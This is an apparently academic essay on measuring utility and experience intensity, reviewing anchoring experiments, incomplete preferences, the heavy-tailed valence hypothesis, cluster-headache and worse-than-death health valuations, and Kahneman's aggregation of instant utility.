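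### Is a poetry reading good or bad?

Whatever price people put on listening to the noise, they at least wanted to be paid for it. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2006), in *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, asked whether people always know if an experience is good or bad. The title refers to the scene in Mark Twain's novel where Tom makes painting a fence look so enjoyable that his friends pay to do it for him.

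Ariely told 146 students at Berkeley that he would read from Walt Whitman's *Leaves of Grass* for 15 minutes the following week. He asked half of them whether they would hypothetically pay $2 to attend, and 3% said yes. He asked the other half whether they would attend if they were paid $2, and 59% said yes. All the students then learned that the reading was free. Of those asked about paying, 35% wanted to attend, compared with 8% of those asked about being paid.

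In a second experiment, 164 MIT students first considered either paying or receiving $10 for a ten-minute poetry reading. Students who had considered paying were, on average, willing to pay for shorter readings, while those who had considered being paid wanted compensation. Both groups named larger sums for longer readings.

The students might have taken the question as a hint about how good the reading would be. To rule this out, a third experiment gave 81 students a one-minute sample and assigned them one of the two questions by the last digit of their social security number. Both questions appeared on the same page, so everyone could see that the assignment was random. Afterwards, 49% of those who had considered paying would attend for free, compared with 9% of the others. The question therefore changed the sign of the value for many students, but the average was negative in both groups.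 Students wanted an average of $1.13 in compensation after the question about paying and $4.46 after the other question.

Ariely and colleagues chose poetry because it is ambiguous, and they accept that some experiences are clearly good or bad. People know that a broken leg is bad, for example, without being asked about it. The experiment is more relevant to mild experiences, where the zero point of a utility scale has to be set.

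### Weaker effects in later experiments

The 2003 paper also included an experiment with ordinary products. First, 55 business students considered whether to buy each item at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number. Students whose numbers were in the top fifth then offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Other researchers have mostly found smaller effects than the 2003 paper did.

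*On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, 2012) repeated this with students at the University of California, Los Angeles, using random numbers from a computer. In the first experiment, 79 students named the lowest price at which they would sell six products. For five of the products, students with the highest numbers asked for only 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as those with the lowest. For a financial calculator the ratio was about 3, but with six products, one large difference could easily be due to chance. When 78 other students said how much they would pay, the calculator's ratio was about 0.7, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

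They also offered 108 students six simple lotteries and found no anchoring. For an even chance of $100, students with the lowest numbers asked for $42 on average and those with the highest asked for $50. Fudenberg and colleagues think anchors matter less for more familiar objects. Another reason may be that people can use a lottery's average payout as a reference point, which is $50 for an even chance of $100, but can't do a similar calculation for a minute of noise.

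Maniadis, Tufano and List repeated the noise experiment most closely, so their result is more informative. Fudenberg and colleagues report that they found a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. Tufano also found that an anchor had no effect on how much money people wanted for drinking a bad-tasting liquid. Other teams found moderate effects for some products and none for peanuts and sports cards.

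Taken together, the experiments on prices show a moderate effect of anchors, smaller than in the early studies, so the threefold difference for the keyboard is a poor guide to how arbitrary prices usually are. The effect tends to be larger outside the laboratory and when the anchor isn't random, and smaller when people are selling. Real money makes no clear difference. Even a weak effect of anchors wouldn't show that people have precise values, though, because many other things can also influence their answers.

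### Paying to avoid electric shocks

Pain is closer to the extreme outcomes at issue, and it is not ambiguous in the way poetry is. In *The Price of Pain and the Value of Suffering*, Vlaev, Seymour and colleagues (2009) created a small market for pain relief. Participants felt electric shocks, then bid some of the money they had just received to avoid more shocks.

In a study by Vlaev and colleagues, people bid money to avoid painful shocks. Their bids depended strongly on the other shocks they had felt recently. They paid more to avoid a medium shock when the others had been weak. They also paid more when they had more money to spend in that round, but their overall wealth made no difference. Vlaev and colleagues conclude that people have no stable exchange rate between pain and money.

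Some of these results are compatible with a stable utility of pain. A medium shock may really feel worse after a series of weak ones, in which case the bids would reflect a change in the experience. This doesn't explain the effect of the money available in each round. A few extra pence hardly change a person's wealth, so relief should be worth about the same to her.

*The aversive value of pain in human decision-making* reports an experiment with a similar pattern. Participants accepted or refused money in return for shocks that ranged from barely painful to the strongest they could tolerate. The value they placed on avoiding a shock rose with the square of the pain they expected, so doubling the expected pain roughly quadrupled that value. But people also wanted more money for the same pain when the highest offer was $10 than when it was $5.

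### A set of utilities instead of one

If people have only a range of acceptable prices, a single utility function is too precise to describe their preferences. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem produces a single function because its completeness axiom requires the agent to be able to compare any two gambles. The mathematician Robert Aumann considered completeness perhaps the most questionable of the axioms, and in 1962 he showed how much of the theory holds without it.

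Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok gave a fuller answer in 2004. They kept transitivity, independence and a form of continuity, but allowed the agent to have no preference between some gambles. Her preferences can then be represented by a set of utility functions, 𝒰. She finds gamble A at least as good as gamble B exactly when

Σ P_A(o) × U(o) ≥ Σ P_B(o) × U(o) for every U in 𝒰.

If some functions in the set favour A and others favour B, she has no preference between them.

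For a finite list of outcomes, the proof is geometric. A move from B to A changes the probability of each outcome, and these changes form a vector. Independence implies that only the vector's direction determines whether the move is an improvement, and that adding two improvements gives another improvement. The improvements therefore form a cone, which includes its boundary because of continuity. Any such cone is an intersection of half-spaces. Each half-space contains the changes that do not lower expected utility under one function, and these functions make up the set. If the agent can compare every pair of options, the cone is itself a half-space, and one function is enough.

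For example, on one of her two possible utility scales, the walker should take the umbrella if the probability of rain is above 1/2, and on the other, if it is above 2/3. If her set contains both scales, she definitely prefers to take the umbrella above 2/3 and to leave it below 1/2. At a probability of 0.6, she has no preference.

Having no preference differs from being indifferent. If she were exactly indifferent, making the umbrella slightly lighter would lead her to prefer taking it. But if the scales disagree by enough, she still has no preference after a small improvement to either option. Similarly, someone who can't say whether a bottle of wine is worth $15 to her is unlikely to become sure when the price falls by a cent.

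The set also shows which medical decisions are clear. Suppose the patient's utility functions make a terrible outcome from 100 to 100,000 times as bad as a headache, and a treatment would spare her one headache. She should take it if the risk of the terrible outcome is below 1 in 100,000, and refuse it if the risk is above 1 in 100. Between those risks, including at the doctor's figure of 1 in 10,000, her preferences don't determine whether she should take it. She should still choose the safer of two otherwise identical treatments.

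A range of utilities can also express ignorance about one true value. More careful measurement could then narrow the range, and she could give each value a probability and take an average. If she has no more precise preference, there is nothing further to measure. Taking an average would then be a new decision about how to treat the terrible outcome, and the result could depend on whether she used the headache or the terrible outcome as the unit.

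### Being unsure of one's own answer

Several experiments have looked for such gaps directly. Robin Cubitt, Daniel Navarro-Martinez and Chris Starmer let people mark the range of sums of money at which they weren't sure whether they preferred the money or a gamble. These ranges varied sensibly from one gamble to another and were fairly stable over time. This suggests that imprecision is a regular feature of people's preferences that practice alone would not remove.

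Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva told participants that they would face the same choice several times in a row. Most still changed their answer in some of the choices, and some paid a small fee to let a coin decide. Someone who maximizes expected utility would never pay for the coin, because a random choice between two options can't be better than the better option. Paying makes more sense for a person who can't decide, though she may also like the coin as a way to spread her risk.

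Changing answers are weaker evidence, because a person with fixed utilities could also give them. The forum post *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* describes a model of such a person, decision field theory, which the psychologists Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend published in 1993. In this model, a person's attention shifts between the possible results of each option, and each moment of attention adds support to one option or another. She chooses an option when its support reaches a threshold. She can choose differently on two occasions even though her payoffs stay the same. With a higher threshold, she takes longer and makes fewer mistakes.

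The economists Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber asked people to price gambles and then say how sure they were that the price was right for them. Enke and Graeber use the term "cognitive uncertainty" for people's doubts about which decision is best for them. The less sure people were, the less their prices responded to the chance of winning. Their prices were closer to the middle, so they seemed to overvalue small chances and undervalue large ones.

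If this also happens when people judge how bad things are, it will distort ratios. Suppose one pain is worth 10 to a person and another 100, but she isn't sure, so she puts 40% of the weight on the middle of the scale, 50. Her answers will be 26 and 80. They are in the right order, and she might give the same ones every time, but they make the second pain look only about three times as bad as the first. This may partly explain why people in the noise experiment asked for 2.3 times as much to hear a sound six times as long, though it could also be that each further second is less unpleasant.

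### The case for preferences people already have

In a 2008 article, the marketing scholar Itamar Simonson argued that researchers have taken the idea of constructed preferences too far. He points out that experimenters tend to look for situations where changing the wording or context makes a difference. People also have what he calls inherent preferences, which they may not discover until they encounter the right object. For example, someone can love a dish she had never heard of, and her liking for it doesn't come from the wording of a question.

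This is a good reason to distrust a sweeping version of the claim. Ariely's participants knew a lot about what they liked. More than 95% of the business students in 2003 valued the keyboard above the computer trackball, whatever their social security number. When experimenters repeat a choice between two gambles, people typically give the same answer around three times in four, which is much better than chance. But a stable preference can be much less precise than a number. A person may always prefer pears to apples without knowing whether a pear is worth 1.2 apples or 3.

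Another defence of utility functions, made by a commenter on the forum post, is that simple models of people who maximize utility predict a lot of real economic behaviour, such as buying less when prices rise. Ariely and colleagues reply to this kind of argument by citing the economist Gary Becker, who showed in 1962 that even consumers who choose at random from what they can afford will buy less of a product when its price rises, because they can afford less of it. So the prediction can be correct even if nobody has a utility function.

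Another commenter asks why nobody has become rich by exploiting other people's inconsistent preferences. He suggests that most people turn down clever-looking bets because they suspect a trick. Someone with gaps in her preferences can similarly protect herself by refusing to swap what she has for something she doesn't clearly prefer.

In the discussion of *Against utility functions*, a post on the same forum, one commenter defends utility functions as an ideal that we need in order to say what a perfectly rational person would do, even if nobody has one yet. Others object that many intelligent people keep violating the axioms after someone explains the violation to them, which may mean that something is wrong with the axioms. Another commenter points out that partial preferences still rank some actions above others, which is enough to call some decisions irrational. This is an informal version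 of the idea of a set of utility functions.

The ideal is useful for deliberation because a person who notices that her answers conflict has a reason to think again, and may end up with preferences she is happier with. But consistency alone doesn't tell her which answer to change. The gambler at the casino could lower her price for the $ bet or decide that she prefers it after all. If two people can reason from the same answers to different utility functions, an analyst can't assume that either function existed before the reasoning began.

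### Extending ratios without a fixed level

Suppose the price a person puts on an unpleasant experience is k × r, where r depends sensibly on the experience and k depends on the anchor set at the start of questioning. If k is the same for a headache and a catastrophe, it cancels when we divide one price by the other. For example, if the catastrophe is priced at 10,000 times the headache, an anchor that doubles both prices leaves that ratio unchanged. The arbitrary value of k therefore doesn't affect decisions where both sides are on the same scale, such as a choice between a certain headache and a small risk of something worse. It matters when the benefit is money or a longer life, because k then affects only one side.

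But we can't be sure that k is the same. In the sour drink experiment, the anchor doubled the exchange rate between a drink and a noise, which have more in common than a headache and a catastrophe do.

The ratio also depends on where zero is set, and the poetry reading shows that this can shift. If a catastrophe is worth minus $10,000, it is about 2,200 times as bad as a reading worth minus $4.46, but about 8,800 times as bad as one worth minus $1.13. A headache is more clearly unpleasant than a poetry reading, so its value should shift less. A worse experience, such as a sprained ankle, would still be a safer unit, because the same shift in the zero would change the ratio less.

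Even the ratios are less coherent than they first appear. In the 2003 auctions, people asked for 2.8 times as much for a minute of noise as for ten seconds after the low anchor, and 4.5 times as much after the high one. The ratio also depends on whether the same person values both amounts. Ariely and colleagues cite a survey in which people were willing to pay about as much to clean up one polluted lake in Ontario as to clean up all of them. The difference is usually greater when one person values both amounts. She may be using information she would otherwise overlook, or she may just think a larger amount should get a larger number.

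The experiment with longer sounds gives three different ratios for the same two experiences, 600 and 100 seconds of noise. Half of the students priced the shortest sound first, and the other half priced the longest first. In the table, we use a power curve to extend each ratio to a sound 100,000 times as long as the 100-second one.

| Answers compared | Prices for 100 and 600 seconds | Ratio | Implied ratio for a sound 100,000 times as long |
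|---|---|---|---|
| First answers from different students | $3.78 and $5.16 | 1.4 | 7 |
| Same students, shortest sound first | $3.78 and $7.15 | 1.9 | 60 |
| Same students, longest sound first | $2.01 and $5.16 | 2.6 | 430 |

The measured ratios differ by less than a factor of two, but the extrapolated ones differ by a factor of about 60. The longest sound would last nearly four months, but no student had listened for more than ten minutes at a time.

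## How well can the worst and best experiences be rated?

Researchers can play students an unpleasant noise and then ask them to put a price on it, but they can't do the same with an experience as extreme as a kidney stone. They have to ask people who remember such an experience or people who imagine it. The two groups often give different answers, and both usually have to answer on a scale with a fixed maximum.

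### How much fits between 0 and 10?

Doctors commonly ask patients to rate pain from 0 (no pain) to 10 (the worst pain possible). If the numbers are proportional to intensity, the worst pain possible is only ten times as intense as a pain rated 1. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023) argue in *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* that the real range is much wider. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is. They hypothesize that the most intense pleasures and pains are at least 100 times as intense as the mildest, and that people can have them often enough for policy to take them into account.

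Gómez-Emilsson and Percy contrast this with "constrained valence", where the range is at most tenfold or experiences beyond that are too rare to matter. Neither hypothesis covers a 40-fold range, and they acknowledge that they haven't specified how common extreme experiences must be. The range also depends on the mildest experience that counts. If the faint pressure of a tight sock counts as a pain, a 100-fold range is less surprising than if the comparison starts with a headache.

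### A survey of the worst memories

The evidence comes from a 2019 pilot survey on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The survey received 110 responses, paid at $1.75 each, and 97 remained after excluding 13 that a bot had probably written. Participants named their three most painful and three most pleasurable experiences and rated each on a slider from 0 to 10, to one decimal place. They then stated how many times worse their most painful experience was than the second most painful, and answered a similar question about pleasure.

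The median stated ratio was 2 for both pain and pleasure. Among the 77 people whose answers were clear and consistent, at least three quarters gave a ratio of 1.5 or more. The slider ratings implied much smaller ratios. For example, ratings of 9.5 and 8.5 imply a ratio of only 1.1. For pain, 86% of participants stated a larger ratio than their ratings implied, and for pleasure, 88% did.

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suggest that the scale has a "kink". People may use it roughly in proportion to intensity up to 8 or 9, then squeeze everything worse into the remaining points. On this view, intensity could rise tenfold or more near the top of the scale. They advise analysts to check whether their conclusions would hold if the step from 8 to 10 were as large as the step from 0 to 8. But this would make a 10 only twice as intense as an 8, so the check tests a much smaller rise than the one they hypothesize.

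### From a ratio of 2 to a range of 100

If the worst experience is twice as intense as the next one, and six more steps of the same size lead down to the mildest, the worst is 128 times as intense as the mildest. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy use this kind of calculation to argue that a 100-fold range is plausible. But the top step may be larger than the rest. For example, a woman's worst pain, a kidney stone, might be 8 times as intense as her mildest, and her second worst, a broken arm, 4 times as intense as her mildest. She would also rate her worst pain as twice as intense as the next, but her pains would span only an eightfold range.

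We could instead assume a distribution for all of a person's painful experiences, but the result depends on which one we choose. Suppose everyone remembers 1,000 painful experiences and, for the median person, the worst is twice as intense as the second worst. The worst is then typically about 700 times as intense as the person's median pain if intensities follow a power law, and about 40,000 times as intense if they follow a log-normal distribution.

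Gómez-Emilsson and Percy simulated people whose experiences follow either a normal or a log-normal distribution, and found that the log-normal matched the survey better. But before comparing the simulations with the survey, they rescaled each set of ratios to run from 0 to 1, which keeps the shape of the distribution but removes the size of the ratios. In the simulation they consider a particularly close fit, the worst experience is typically only about 1.2 times as intense as the second worst. They note that a wider log-normal distribution would fit better.

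In *Logarithmic Scales of Pleasure and Pain*, Gómez-Emilsson (2019) had already tried a much wider distribution, with one value for each day of a 45-year-old's life. It gives ratios like those in the survey, but it also makes a typical person's worst day over 300 million times as painful as her median day. He concedes that a normal distribution with suitable parameters could also produce large ratios.

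### Who answered, and what they compared

The sample is small, and people who do online tasks for pay may not be typical. Gómez-Emilsson says he required "Masters" status for 90 of the 110 responses, and that Mechanical Turk gives this status to workers with a good record. The 2023 article describes the participants as highly educated because they needed a "master's qualification", but the status doesn't measure education. Some participants may also have exaggerated or typed a number without much thought. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy accept that they can't rule this out, and suggest that a larger survey should also test how well people judge ratios in other contexts.

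The survey didn't specify how long an experience could last. The death of a father was the most common entry among the worst experiences (19 mentions), followed by childbirth (16). Someone who compares months of grief with a day of labour may call the grief worse partly because it lasted longer. In that case, her ratio doesn't measure how intense either experience was at any one moment.

Memory could bias the ratios in either direction. A participant may remember her worst experience clearly but pick the second worst almost at random from a dozen candidates, which would make the ratio too large. In reply, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy point out that several of their choices work against the hypothesis. Participants rated their experiences on the slider first, so anyone who wanted to be consistent had a reason to state a small ratio. The median was still 2 when they interpreted unclear answers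 in the way least favourable to the hypothesis. They also expect that most people have never had the most intense experiences possible.

A more basic problem is that "twice as bad" may not express a ratio. In 1961, the psychologist Warren Torgerson proposed that people perceive only one kind of relation between two sensations, and report it as a ratio or a difference depending on the instructions. If so, a participant might rate two pains 9.5 and 8.5 and also call the first "twice as bad" because it was clearly worse. The gap between stated ratios and slider ratings would then not be evidence of a kink.

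The philosopher Michael Plant expects people to use such scales in proportion, because this makes their ratings easiest for others to understand. In a pilot study that Gómez-Emilsson and Percy cite, 56% of participants said they did so. This is weak support for Plant, especially since the study was about how people judge their lives, not how they rate extreme pain.

### Tests that remain to be done

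Gómez-Emilsson and Percy list five predictions, and the pilot tested two of them: the ratio between the top two experiences and the shape of the distribution. To test the others, researchers could ask people to compare their most intense experience with their mildest, compare both with an average one, or judge the most extreme experiences they can imagine. Another proposal is to ask people how many fairly pleasant days they would exchange for bland ones to have one more day as good as their best. This would avoid asking for ratios, but the answers could still depend on how the question is asked.

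They also describe a thought experiment that doesn't rely on ratings. An experimenter increases a person's pain in tiny amounts, starting from none, and adds one to her score whenever she notices a change. A person with a wider range of experience should reach a higher score. But converting the score into intensity also requires knowing how much each step increases the intensity. Gómez-Emilsson (2022), in *Review of Log Scales*, suggests that each noticeable step multiplies the intensity by a constant. If a person notices 100 steps of equal size, the last pain is 100 times as intense as the first. If each step instead makes the pain 10% more intense, the last pain is about 12,500 times as intense as the first.

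In the same review, he calls the general idea of a long tail roughly correct and the quantitative analysis unfinished. His description of the analysis is fair, but the pilot survey also only weakly supports the general idea.

### Stings and cluster headaches

Some people who know extreme pain well have described it on logarithmic scales. The entomologist Justin Schmidt rated insect stings from 1 to 4 and said that one sting at each level was as bad as about ten at the level below. A bullet ant sting, rated 4, would be as bad as about 100 honeybee stings, rated 2. On the KIP scale for cluster headaches, a 10 is ten times as intense as a 5. If every point multiplies the intensity by the same factor, a 10 is about 63 times as intense as a 1, which is less than the hypothesis requires. The factor of ten in both scales is a rule of thumb that nobody derived from measurements.

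Cluster headaches cause attacks of severe pain behind the eye, most lasting between 15 minutes and three hours. *Quantifying the global burden of extreme pain from cluster headaches* (Parra, 2024) cites an international survey of 1,604 patients, who rated the pain 9.7 out of 10 on average. Many had also experienced other severe pains, and they rated labour 7.2, kidney stones 6.9 and bone fractures 5.2. In the Mechanical Turk survey, by contrast, the six people who listed a broken arm among their worst experiences rated it 8.3. They may have had unusually bad fractures, since they only listed their worst pains. But they had probably also never felt anything like a cluster headache, so a broken arm was closer to the top of their scale.

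Extreme pain could therefore be much worse than most people imagine, even if everyone's ratings are proportional to intensity as they understand it. People who haven't experienced extreme pain would rate their own worst pains too high. The patients' ratings avoid this problem, but we can't tell from them how much worse a 9.7 is than a 5.2. The table compares three rules for converting ratings into intensity. In the last two, a 10 is 10,000 times as intense as a 1.

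| Intensity | 9.7 compared with 5.2 | 9.7 compared with 7.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to the rating | 1.9 times | 1.4 times |
| Proportional to the fourth power of the rating | 12 times | 4 times |
| Multiplied by the same factor at every point | 100 times | 16 times |

The last column matters because recalled pain may differ from pain reported at the time. Parra describes a study in which 57 patients recorded 500 attacks in a diary, and the median rating for untreated attacks was only 7.0. In another study, 42 patients each recorded one typical attack, and 69% rated it at least 9. The difference may come from which attacks the patients recorded, and it greatly changes the estimate of total suffering under the steeper rules.

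Parra uses such rules to compare cluster headaches, which affect about 3 million people a year, with migraine, which affects more than a billion. Cluster headaches cause more total suffering if a rating of 10 counts 10,000 times as much as a rating of 1. The calculation applies the heavy-tailed valence hypothesis but does not test it, and the pilot survey can't distinguish a factor of 10,000 from a factor of 100.

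### How bad can a state worse than death be?

Health economists ask people what they would give up for better health, rather than how intense an experience is. The time trade-off, a common method, finds how many healthy years someone considers as good as a longer life in poor health. Respondents must be asked a different question about states they consider worse than death.

In a British survey of about 3,000 people in 1993, interviewers offered these respondents a choice between dying immediately and living for ten more years. They would spend the first part of the ten years in the bad state and the last t years in full health. The interviewer varied t until the respondent was indifferent. Death has a utility of 0 and a year of full health a utility of 1, so if a year in the bad state has a utility of h,

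(10 − t) × h + t = 0, and therefore h = −t/(10 − t).

The smallest step in the interview was three months, so the largest value of t was 9.75 years, which gives a lowest possible value of −9.75/0.25, or −39. This limit depends on the size of the step, and would have been −119 with one-month steps and −519 with one-week steps.

Analysts rescaled the values so that a few very low ones wouldn't dominate the averages. British analysts replaced −t/(10 − t) with −t/10, while a later American study divided the original values by 39.

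| Healthy years needed (t) | Original value | British rescaling | American rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.03 |
| 9 | −9 | −0.9 | −0.23 |
| 9.5 | −19 | −0.95 | −0.49 |
| 9.75 | −39 | −0.975 | −1 |

Suppose nine people give a state a value of 0.5 and a tenth gives it −39. The average is −3.45, far worse than death, but after either rescaling it is about 0.35, clearly better than death. The rescaled values no longer represent how many healthy years would make up for a year in the bad state. For the worst state in the EQ-5D, a widely used health questionnaire, the published value was −0.59 in Britain and −0.11 in the United States. The two populations may have different preferences, but at least part of this difference comes from the rescaling.

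The EuroQol Group, which maintains the questionnaire, now recommends a different method for states worse than death. Respondents compare ten years in full health followed by ten years in the bad state with a shorter life of x years in full health. If they are indifferent between the two, 10 + 10h = x, where h is the value of a year in the bad state, so h = x/10 − 1. Because x can't be negative, the lowest value is −1, and no rescaling is necessary.

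However, the method can't distinguish between people who rate the state slightly below −1 and those who rate it far below −1, because all of them would rather die immediately than have ten healthy years followed by ten bad ones. Some analysts therefore treat an answer of −1 as "−1 or lower" when they estimate the average. To record a value of −39 for a ten-year state, an interviewer would have to offer 390 healthy years beforehand.

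Both methods also assume that ten years in a state is ten times as bad as one year. In 1982, Sutherland and colleagues found that many people would accept some poor states of health for a short time but would rather die than stay in them for long. A value based on ten years may therefore be wrong for a week of the same suffering.

### Patients and outsiders

Most people in these surveys have never been in the worst states they rate. Patients usually rate their own condition higher than outsiders do. In a 1978 Canadian study, for example, members of the public gave life on dialysis a value of 0.39, while dialysis patients gave it 0.56.

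Locked-in syndrome is a more extreme case. People with this condition are conscious but almost completely paralysed, and many can communicate only by moving their eyes or blinking. For *A survey on self-assessed well-being in a cohort of chronic locked-in syndrome patients*, Bruno and colleagues (2011) sent a questionnaire to 168 members of a French patients' association. Of the 91 who replied, 65 gave a usable answer about their well-being. The scale ran from −5, as bad as the worst period of the person's life before the syndrome, to +5, as good as the best. Forty-seven people (72%) reported being happy, with a median score of +3, and 18 (28%) reported being unhappy, with a median of −4.

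Because 103 members gave no usable answer, the share who were happy could be anywhere from 28%, if all of those members were unhappy, to 89%, if all of them were happy. The unhappiest people may have been less likely to reply or to join an association. Respondents also needed help to answer, often from their caregivers, whom they may not have wanted to upset. The survey is still good evidence that some people are happy in a condition that many outsiders consider unbearable, but not that most are.

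Adaptation is one explanation for the gap. People can get used to a disability and find new sources of enjoyment, and outsiders may underestimate how much. People who had been locked in for longer tended to be happier, which fits this explanation. But each person was surveyed only once, so the results can't show that anyone became happier over time. Some of the unhappiest may have died earlier.

Better evidence comes from dialysis patients. Riis and colleagues (2005) gave 49 patients and 49 healthy people handheld computers that prompted them to report their mood at random times for a week. The two groups reported similar moods, although healthy people expected dialysis patients to feel much worse. Because participants reported how they felt at the time, memory errors can't explain the result. However, adaptation isn't complete for every condition. In a study of German and British households,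 Richard Lucas (2007) found a lasting drop in life satisfaction among people who became disabled.

Outsiders' ignorance can't be the whole explanation, either. In 2006, Smith and colleagues compared people living with a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen for waste, with people whose colostomy had been reversed. The former patients valued life with a colostomy less than the current patients did, although both groups had experienced it. The current patients may have adapted in ways that the former patients had forgotten, or the former patients may have needed to feel that their recovery was worthwhile.

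People can also feel happy without wanting to live at any cost. In the French survey, 58% of respondents did not want doctors to resuscitate them if their heart stopped, though only 7% said they wanted euthanasia. Their happiness ratings are closer to experienced utility, while their preferences about resuscitation are closer to decision utility.

Outsiders may overestimate how bad a permanent disability is, but we can't assume they exaggerate how bad other extreme experiences are. A person has years to adapt to paralysis, while a cluster headache typically peaks within about nine minutes, so outsiders may underestimate how bad a short attack of extreme pain is.

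### Experiences of a new kind

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some of these judgments are impossible in principle. Suppose a woman wants to decide whether to have her first child based on what her life would be like. The value of being a parent depends partly on how it feels, which Paul says she can't know beforehand because it is a new kind of experience for her. She therefore can't assign it a utility or choose by maximizing expected utility. Having a child may also change what she cares about, so it is unclear whether her present or future preferences should count.

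Some new experiences don't cause this problem. Paul accepts that people can know a shark attack would be bad without having been through one. That is enough to choose an ordinary swim over a shark attack. But it isn't enough to decide whether the pleasure of swimming is worth a tiny risk of an attack, because that depends on how bad an attack would be.

Richard Pettigrew replied in 2015 that not knowing a utility is like not knowing any other fact. The woman can assign probabilities to the possible utilities of being a parent and use the weighted average. She can base the probabilities on what other parents report, especially those who resemble her. Paul objects that someone who relies on such statistics is no longer choosing from her own point of view. This is a reasonable concern about whether the choice is authentic, but it doesn't show that the choice would be irrational. People also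 rely on others' reports when they choose a medical treatment.

Pettigrew's method works well if the possible utilities are fairly close together, but it is much harder to apply if we don't know how ratings translate into utilities. Suppose someone uses the French survey to estimate the value of being locked in. With a 72% chance of +3 and a 28% chance of −4, the average is about +1. But if the utility of an experience rated −4 is actually below about −8, the average becomes negative. The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis allows for much larger distortions.

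The patient offered a risky treatment to avoid a headache has a similar problem. She should take it only if the terrible outcome is less than 10,000 times as bad as the headache. Suppose her middle estimate of this ratio is 1,000, with log-normal uncertainty. The table shows how the average ratio depends on how unsure she is.

| She is about two-thirds sure that her estimate is right within a factor of | Average ratio | Half of this average comes from ratios above | Probability she gives to such ratios |
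|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,800 | 3,300 | 14% |
| 10 | 14,000 | 200,000 | 1% |
| 100 | 40 million | 1.6 trillion | 2 in a million |

She should take the treatment in the top row and refuse it in the other two, although her middle estimate is the same in all three. If she is in the top row, reports from people who have had the outcome could show whether ratios above 3,300 are as common as she thinks. In the bottom row, the average depends on ratios so improbable that she would need reports from millions of people to check them, and all of those people would have the same difficulty putting a number on what they felt.

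## What would one need to know about an agent's inner states?

People would not have to put numbers on their feelings if an instrument could measure them directly. The economist Francis Edgeworth imagined one in 1881 and called it a hedonimeter. It would plot the intensity of a person's pleasure from moment to moment, and the area under the curve would be her total happiness. He pictured its pointer staying near zero for hours and occasionally jumping towards infinity.

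Nobody has built a hedonimeter, but the idea helps to show what we would need in order to work out someone's utilities from her inner states:

- a quantity inside the agent that plays the role of utility;
- a zero and a unit for this quantity;
- a link function, which connects the quantity to something we can observe, such as a rating or a neuron's firing rate, and which holds beyond the range where anyone has checked it;
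- a rule for adding up moments over time;
- a rule that connects what the agent feels to what she prefers.

### Adding up moments

The rule for adding up moments has the most complete theory. In *Back to Bentham*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin start from instant utility, which is how good or bad a single moment feels, with zero for a moment that is neither. They then propose three conditions for ranking whole episodes, such as a medical procedure or a holiday.

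1. Adding a neutral stretch of time to an episode does not change its total utility.
2. Raising the instant utility of some moments never lowers the total.
3. If we replace one part of an episode with a part that has a higher total, the total of the whole episode rises.

They prove that a ranking meets these conditions exactly when it follows the sum

∫ v(u(t)) dt,

where u(t) is instant utility at time t. The function v never falls as instant utility rises, and it gives a neutral moment a value of zero.

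A mild headache can serve as a standard to show roughly why this works for painful episodes. If we replace each part of an episode with an equally bad stretch of mild headache, the whole episode stays equally bad. Its total badness is then the number of minutes of headache.

The function v is needed because readings of instant utility only have to rank moments. Its values come from trade-offs between intensity and duration. If one minute of pain rated 8 is as bad as three minutes of pain rated 6, then v(8) is three times v(6), even though 8 is not three times 6.

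Someone still has to judge these trade-offs, which is hardest for the worst pains. If a minute of cluster headache is as bad as a day of mild headache, it is 1,440 times as bad as a minute of mild headache. If it is as bad as a month of mild headache, it is about 43,000 times as bad. The formula also implies that some length of mild headache is as bad as an hour of the worst pain. This resembles Yudkowsky's claim about dust specks but concerns a single life.

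The order of the moments doesn't affect the sum, although most people would rather have a holiday that ends well. Kahneman and colleagues can reply that the pleasure of looking back also occurs at some moment and is counted then. One episode they describe includes both a safari in Kenya and the later evenings of slides and stories. By the same reasoning, if an injury changes the rest of someone's life, the episode lasts for the rest of that life, and most of its moments haven't happened yet.

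Over such long periods, a small error in the neutral point can outweigh an extreme experience. Suppose an hour of mild headache has a value of −1 and an hour of severe pain has a value of −1,000. A person is awake for about 5,800 hours a year. If we misplace the neutral point by 0.2 per hour, a fifth of the value of a mild headache, her total for each year changes by almost 1,200, which is more than the hour of severe pain subtracts. This error cancels when we compare two lives of the same length, but not when one of the outcomes is death.

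### Memory as an instrument

Patients can already serve as a crude hedonimeter by rating their pain during a procedure. In the colonoscopy studies, they did this and afterwards rated the total pain they remembered. According to *Mental effort and discomfort*, their memories depended mainly on the worst and last moments, and somewhat on the average, but did not reflect the sum. *From Experience to Memory* describes a 1993 experiment with a similar result, in which people moved a slider to show how they felt while watching short films.

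The peak-end rule, a simple version of this finding, predicts remembered pain by averaging the pain at the worst and last moments. Suppose a procedure causes nine minutes of pain at 6 and a final minute at 8. The ratings add up to 62, and the rule predicts a remembered pain of 8. If the doctor adds five minutes at 3 to the end, the sum rises to 77 but the predicted memory falls to 5.5. This fits the trial in which patients rated a longer colonoscopy better.

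*Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* describes a similar experiment with cold water. People held a hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. On another occasion, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15 °C, which most still found painful. When the experimenters let them choose which experience to repeat, most chose the longer one.

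However, the end of an experience doesn't always affect how people remember it. In *Effect of the trajectory of exertional breathlessness on symptom recall and anticipation*, 47 people finished an exercise test with two easier minutes. Their worst breathlessness explained 43% of the variation in how much breathlessness they later recalled, and adding their breathlessness at the end explained no more.

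Duration neglect matters less for surveys that ask only how intense someone's worst pain was. But even the worst moment explained less than half of the variation in these memories, and the participants were recalling minutes of breathlessness rather than agony from years earlier.

### Neurons that follow the value of juice

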